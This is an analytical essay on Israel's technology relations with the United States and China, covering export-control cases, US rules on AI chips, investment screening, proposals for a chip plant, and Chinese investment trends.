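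In April 2023 the bureau fined two Seagate companies, one in Singapore and one in the United States, $300 million in a settlement. The fine was the largest civil penalty the bureau had ever imposed and more than double Seagate's net profit on the sales. Seagate also had to accept annual inspections, and the bureau warned that Seagate would lose its right to export controlled goods if it broke the rules again within five years. Granot and Rosenblatt point out that hard drives are not cutting-edge technology and that the sales came before Washington tightened its controls on China in October 2022. They expect harsher penalties for breaches of the newer rules.

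The case is good evidence of how far American law extends, but weaker evidence of what would happen to an Israeli company. One of the two companies fined was American, and a group with so much business in the United States could hardly refuse to pay. A small Israeli exporter with no American assets would be harder to fine, but it could lose access to American parts and software. The bureau has blacklisted two Israeli companies, NSO Group and Candiru, but for their spyware rather than for sales to China. Granot and Rosenblatt cite no Israeli company that Washington has punished for selling to China.

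Israel is cautious about exporting technology to China, though less so than Washington. Granot and Rosenblatt write that it bars arms sales to China and grants civilian export licences "sparingly". The economy ministry requires exporters to declare in writing that no foreign country restricts the re-export of their goods, so companies must know American law themselves. Granot and Rosenblatt want the government to tell companies about American concerns early, so that they can quietly stop a sale before Washington penalises them.

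### The AI chips Israel wants to buy

In January 2025 the issue shifted from what Israel could sell to China to what Israel could buy. In its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers for access to advanced AI chips. A small group of close allies could buy freely, and countries such as China could buy almost nothing. Israel was in the middle tier with most of the world, where each country would have had a quota of very roughly 50,000 leading chips of the time through 2027, with separate permits for operators that Washington trusted.

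Israeli politicians reacted badly to the American limits on chips. The Knesset's innovation committee held an emergency meeting, where its chair, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, said Washington was signalling that Israel did not fit its vision for AI, according to Ynet's *Left out of the future*. The Defence Ministry's head of AI said Israel was discussing the limits with the Americans. Meanwhile, the defence establishment was hurrying to buy chips before the limits took effect.

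Farkash-Hacohen's reading of American motives is doubtful. Poland and Switzerland were in the same tier, so a country did not need a Chinese-run port to end up there. But the rule did show how exposed Israel was. Nvidia does some of its most important development work in Israel, and the country still did not make the top tier.

The limits never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and several American partners, according to Morrison Foerster. Israel was one of many countries that benefited. But the rule's worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

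That new rule, which sets the current terms, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Israel is not on this list. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores the licence requirements that applied to three groups of countries before 2025. The bureau's country list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, puts Israel both in a group of partners and in several groups of countries that raise concerns, one of them over missile technology. Before 2025, Israel's place among the partners exempted it from the AI chip requirement. In June 2026 such an exemption still applied to less powerful AI chips, under eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*. If the November rule also restored the exemption for the most powerful chips, an ordinary Israeli buyer needs no licence.

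The rule's licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies also applies in Israel. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small for a modern AI data centre. A centre also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. The bureau says it may restrict chip exports to countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their status, so an Israeli operator that rented computing power to a Chinese company without a licence could put the whole country's chip imports or status at risk.

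For now, Israel expects to receive many more AI chips. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced a large expansion of AI infrastructure in Israel with four partners. Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) puts the commitment at 200,000 processors, to be delivered over about four years, an estimated twentyfold increase in the number used for AI in the country. The one regulatory obstacle it mentions comes from Israel's own electricity authority, which stopped issuing licences to data centre developers in July.

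## What do they advise Israel to do, and how has the advice fared?

Segev and Lavi ended their 2019 article with three recommendations, meant to keep Israel on good terms with both powers. Israel should talk regularly with the United States and other Western countries, mainly through its defence and intelligence services, and take their positions into account when making policy. The government should assess the risks of advanced technology and set up controls at every level, so that Israeli AI and cyber technology does not reach "unauthorized foreign entities". It should also open a regular channel to Beijing to explain Israel's position, prevent misunderstandings and keep China from losing face.

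Segev and Lavi's advice on controls leans towards Washington. Israel was then preparing its investment screening, and they wanted the rules to match American demands. But they also called strong economic relations with China highly important and wanted to limit the harm to those relations from new restrictions. They do not say what Israel should do if an American demand would seriously damage those relations, or who would decide which foreign buyers are unauthorised.

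### Dialogue with Washington

Israel and the United States established a formal technology dialogue in July 2022. Four months earlier, INSS and two Washington think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), had published a joint paper on China. Its starting point, as Mosaic's *Navigating China's Role in the U.S.-Israel Relationship* (2022) summarises it, was that Israel saw China mainly as an economic partner, while Washington increasingly saw it as a global rival. Schanzer, Efron and Rasser (2022) wanted the two governments to align their strategy, regulation and economic cooperation at the same time. They proposed measures including a joint working group on technology policy, unofficial talks alongside the official ones, and better oversight of dual-use technology and investments.

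The July statement announced cooperation on pandemics, AI, climate and quantum computing. It also promised more coordination on research security, investment screening and export controls. It did not mention China, but Orion and Efron thought concern about China explained these promises and the choice of the two national security councils to lead the talks. They summed up the new position as "Israel alongside the United States, even if not against China".

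Orion and Efron write that the joint paper helped officials design the agreement. Efron had co-written the paper, so they were not neutral judges, and the two governments had not published the steps that led to their statement. Still, the overlap between the proposals and the promises makes some influence plausible. None of the proposals they list resembles Segev and Lavi's channel to Beijing.

The dialogue began quickly. In INSS's *Whither the China Policy of the Sixth Netanyahu Government?* (January 2023), Orion listed two meetings in Washington, in August and September 2022, and several working groups, including one on "trusted tech ecosystems". Thomas Nides, the American ambassador, said the two governments had reached understandings on closer oversight of technology sales to China, and senior American officials praised Israel's progress. Orion thought Israel had quietly changed its policy,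 even though Chinese companies were still working on Haifa's port and Tel Aviv's light railway.

The benefit to Israel is harder to find. According to Orion and Efron, only Britain, Australia and Japan had similar agreements with Washington in 2022. After two and a half years of dialogue with Israel, the Biden administration's short-lived 2025 limits on AI chips put those three countries in the top tier and Israel in the middle one, with less access.

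### Controls on technology

Israel has been slower to act on the advice about controls. On 12 October 2022 the government passed a resolution to strengthen its advisory committee on foreign investments, which had no say over the sale of most start-ups. Universities were another gap. Casey Babb wrote in INSS's *Proceed with Caution* (2022) that every Israeli university had Chinese partners and that the public knew little about how the government protected sensitive research. In 2017 the University of Haifa had agreed with a Chinese state research institute and a Chinese company to set up three AI centres, two of them in China. AI was one of the technologies Segev and Lavi wanted Israel to guard.

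Babb found little public information on whether Israel had lost research to China. He thought Israel might be keeping quiet about Chinese espionage or failing to detect it, but acknowledged that there might be little to detect. He recommended guidelines for research agreements, better screening of foreign students and an advice service for researchers, like the one Britain set up in 2021.

Orion and Efron think Israel limited its investment screening because the government feared slowing the high-tech sector. Some American critics think it wanted to avoid offending China. *The China Factor in U.S.-Israel Relations*, a Jerusalem Post commentary written before the 2020 US election, argues that Israel left out much of high technology for this reason and antagonised American officials instead. Orion and Efron's explanation is more convincing, because the screening applies to investors from every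 country. Extending it to start-ups would have burdened mainly Americans, who invest far more in Israel than the Chinese do. Sapir's *China and the Future of the US-Israel Alliance* (2023) adds that the Knesset had not put the screening into law, which fed doubts in Washington.

Israel could spare most investors and reduce the cost to high-tech by screening only Chinese investors, but that would openly affront Beijing, which Segev and Lavi wanted to avoid. They don't discuss this trade-off or estimate what their controls would cost Israeli companies.

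These critics are not asking Israel to shut out all Chinese business. The Jerusalem Post commentary says trade with China need not stop, but it asks Israel to treat civilian data, surveillance technology and communications equipment as security matters even when they have no military use. In *Chastity Belt and Road?*, Orion answered harsher complaints that Israel was coming under China's influence. He agreed that Israel's interests lie with the United States but wrote that China is not Israel's enemy.

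### How close to Washington?

Later authors at INSS disagree about how far Israel should align with the United States. In a January 2024 memorandum, Sobelman and T.Z. wrote that Washington was demanding that its partners help restrict Chinese chipmaking. But they advised Israel to "navigate wisely between the two superpowers", which is close to Segev and Lavi's position. Their main concern was Israel's own capacity. They thought Israel's standing as an innovative country had already declined and that market forces alone would not restore it, so they called for a national plan for developing, manufacturing and trading chips.

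Yochai Guiski set clearer priorities in INSS's *American Strategy and Policy toward China* (June 2025). He wants Israel to find a "U.S. favored middle ground," with a stronger alliance with Washington and profitable but better controlled trade with China. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey try to gain by leaving both powers unsure of their position, but Guiski thinks Israel would gain little by doing the same and would weaken its relationship with the only ally that can arm it. If Israel has to choose between the two powers, as it might in a crisis over Taiwan, he says it should choose the United States.

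Like Segev and Lavi, Guiski recommends regular talks with both governments and stronger controls on exports and investment. He writes that the main things Washington will not accept are transfers of military or dual-use technology, significant Chinese access to Israeli infrastructure or networks, and a lack of effective controls, while Beijing expects good business relations and no public provocation. He suggests that Israel develop its Chinese ties in less sensitive fields such as agricultural technology. He also wants one government body to set policy on China, because different regulators can now follow different rules. He was asking for this six years after Segev and Lavi's article, which suggests that Israel had followed little of their advice on controls.

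Some Israelis object that they cannot rely on Washington to protect their interests. One expert complained in JNS's *Experts call on Israel to adopt more proactive role in US-China conflict* that Israel had accepted tight constraints because the United States expected it to. When Washington planned to limit Israel's access to AI chips, Ynet asked whether future restrictions might even stop the American company Palantir from working with the Israeli army. Guiski acknowledges that the United States held back some arms shipments during the war in Gaza, but he answers that no other country could replace American weapons and diplomatic support. This is a good reason not to break with Washington, but it also leaves Israel with little protection if an administration changes its mind.

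The experts in the JNS article offer Japan as a model because it balances security against the interests of its companies and has pushed for milder measures than Washington's. But Japan also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, after American pressure. Japan had influence partly because Washington needed its cooperation, and Israel would need something the United States wanted as much.

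### Pax Silica and the chip factory

Israel's best chance to offer such a thing may be Pax Silica, a US-led declaration of December 2025 on AI and its supply chains. Guiski had advised Israel six months earlier to join American efforts to secure supply chains, and Israel did so. Fadlon and Ben Tzur report that by May 2026 it had also signed an AI cooperation agreement with the United States, and they see both steps as deeper integration into a supply system led by Washington.

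In *The Next Battle for Artificial Intelligence*, Lorber (2026) wants Israel to go much further. She reads Pax Silica as a change in American strategy, from denying technology to rivals towards building a network of trusted partners, each supplying what it does best. Israel already designs chips for many of the world's leading companies. Lorber proposes that it make advanced chip manufacturing a national goal and try to attract a plant, perhaps one run by TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The Gulf states would provide energy and land for data centres. Israel and the United States would also look into a joint reserve of chips and computing power for emergencies.

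Her main economic argument is that designers and factories gain from being close together. Improving the production process by a few per cent can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and engineers can make such improvements faster if they work near the production line. That may be true, but distance has not been much of a handicap for Nvidia, which came to dominate AI chips while designing them in California and Israel and having them made in Taiwan.

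An advanced plant would cost tens of billions of dollars, use a great deal of electricity and water, and need protection from missiles. Lorber replies that other sites have dangers too, since Taiwan faces a threat from China, Japan has earthquakes, and Arizona is short of water. She also points to Israel's air defences. But an investor choosing between Israel and Arizona would probably take into account that Iranian missiles got through those defences in June 2025 and hit Haifa's oil refinery and the Weizmann Institute, a leading research centre.

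Lorber also admits that a factory in Israel would not guarantee chips for Israel. The Hebrew edition of her paper explains that a foreign owner might already have promised much of the output to customers abroad, and Israel could not divert it without a legal right to do so. She therefore suggests contracts that give Israel priority in an emergency, payments to reserve production capacity, and stockpiles of critical parts. She says Israel could arrange much of this with factories in other countries at far lower cost.

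At that point she favours more chip design and advanced packaging (joining several chips in one unit), some local production for critical needs, supply agreements with partners, and a careful study of whether to build an advanced plant. This is more cautious than her first recommendation, which makes advanced manufacturing a national goal without waiting for such a study.

Others have advised against such ambitions. Sobelman and T.Z. thought Israel would probably never lead the world in making chips, but could lead in developing new ones. The Israel Innovation Authority (2026), the government agency that supports high-tech, wrote in its AI strategy that Israel cannot and should not compete with great powers by imitating them. Lorber does not want Israel to replace Taiwan, so the disagreement is partly about scale. But a cutting-edge plant would still put Israel in a very expensive race.

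None of Lorber's seven recommendations mentions China. Segev and Lavi had thought Israel should protect its relations with Beijing while tightening its controls. Lorber treats China mainly as the competitor that makes the American network necessary.

### Why did Chinese investment fall?

Figures that Fadlon and Ben Tzur collected from Israel's finance ministry and the IVC Research Center, a private data company, do not show a simple drop in the number of deals after the screening began. A drop would be expected if Israel's restrictions had driven Chinese investors away.

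| Year | Chinese investment in Israel | Number of deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 76 |
| 2019 | – | 40 |
| 2020 | $1.63 billion | 59 |
| 2021 | $470 million | 47 |
| 2022 | $343 million | 42 |
| 2023 | $39 million | 13 |
| 2024 | about $800 million | 19 |
| 2025 | – | 5 (on available data) |

The number of deals nearly halved in 2019, but the government only set up the screening late that year. The screening also left out most technology deals, so it cannot directly explain why Chinese investors bought into fewer start-ups. It may still have discouraged some investors by signalling that they were less welcome.

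The war does not explain most of the decline either. It began only in October 2023, and investment had already fallen by almost four-fifths between 2020 and 2022. At the 2022 rate, Chinese investors would have made about 30 deals in 2023 before the war began, but they made 13 in the whole year. The war can better explain why the number of deals stayed so low afterwards. The games deal behind the 2024 rebound was worth about $700 million, and the buyer, Playtika, was a Chinese-owned Israeli company.

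China's own choices probably mattered a great deal. Beijing began restricting some foreign investments in late 2016, and Chinese investment abroad fell from that year's peak of $196 billion. From 2021, tighter rules at home also made Chinese technology companies more cautious. In January 2023, before the war, Orion had pointed to such causes, along with the pandemic and American policy on chips, and thought they mattered more than anything the Israeli government had done.

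Israeli policy is easier to see in infrastructure. In January 2022 Israel disqualified a group that included two Chinese companies from bidding for new light rail lines in Tel Aviv, according to Babb. Fadlon and Ben Tzur think security screening is probably why Chinese companies met obstacles in such projects. But Israel has not excluded Chinese companies from all infrastructure, and in 2025 some signed contracts worth about 7 billion shekels to build power plants for Dalia Energy, an Israeli company.

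Fadlon and Ben Tzur advise Israel to keep strengthening its screening but not to give up Chinese investment altogether. They want the government to agree with Washington on which sectors should stay open, and they suggest financial technology and parts of the life sciences. The life sciences may cause trouble, because they report that the United States now reviews foreign investment in biotechnology for possible military uses.

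### China since October 2023

The war strained relations with China more than any Israeli restriction on technology had. China did not explicitly condemn the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and within days its foreign minister said Israel had gone beyond self-defence. In 2024 China told the International Court of Justice that Palestinians had a right to armed resistance, and hosted Hamas and other Palestinian factions for reconciliation talks. Guiski, who draws partly on two papers Lavi wrote that year, thinks China took this position mainly to undermine the United States.

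If he is right, a channel for explaining Israeli technology policy would have made little difference, because China was not reacting to that policy. The hostility also had older roots, since China has supported the Palestinians for decades. Segev and Lavi had the narrower aim of limiting the damage from Israel's own restrictions, and their advice on that has not been seriously tested. Babb recounts that China reportedly warned Israel against harming it under "external pressure", but trade in goods has kept growing.

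Israel still wants to talk to China. President Isaac Herzog asked to meet China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and they met in Baku on 15 October 2026. Herzog said Israel wanted to expand cooperation in science, technology and investment, according to Xinhua's *Chinese FM meets Israeli president* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency, and its report does not indicate whether they discussed American restrictions. The offer came ten months after Pax Silica and resembles the vague reassurance that Lavi had called walking between the raindrops, though this time Israel was reassuring Beijing. Herzog's role is largely ceremonial, and Israelis voted in a general election later that month, so his offer does not determine what the next government will do.

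China's ambassador, Xiao Junzheng, gave his government's view in early November. Ruderman (2026), in *China envoy tells JNS*, quotes him calling Israel a friend of China. The Yeshiva World's *NO APOLOGIES* (2026) reports that he dismissed Israeli worries about Chinese-built infrastructure. He claimed that no other country working with China had raised such concerns and that no Israeli agency had shown China evidence of a threat. He also said the projects had kept running under missile and drone attack and had helped Israel during the war.

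His first claim is wrong. Australia and Britain traded heavily with China and still kept Huawei out of their 5G networks over security concerns. His point about evidence is stronger, since INSS authors have not documented a case of Chinese sabotage through these projects. But Israel worries about what a Chinese operator could do in a future crisis, and a good record so far cannot rule that out. An intelligence service with evidence would also be unlikely to show it to the Chinese embassy.

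Iran is the harder issue for Beijing. The Yeshiva World cites a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on Iranian customs data, that about 1,300 shipments of dual-use parts went from China to Iran's defence ministry in the first half of 2026. Such parts can go into missiles and drones. In The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese Israel envoy rejects claims Beijing provides military assistance to Iran*, Xiao said China's dealings with Iran followed international law and rejected claims of military aid as baseless. He referred to "lethal weapons", a term that would not cover most dual-use parts. Israel and the United States worry about Israeli companies selling the same kind of goods to China.
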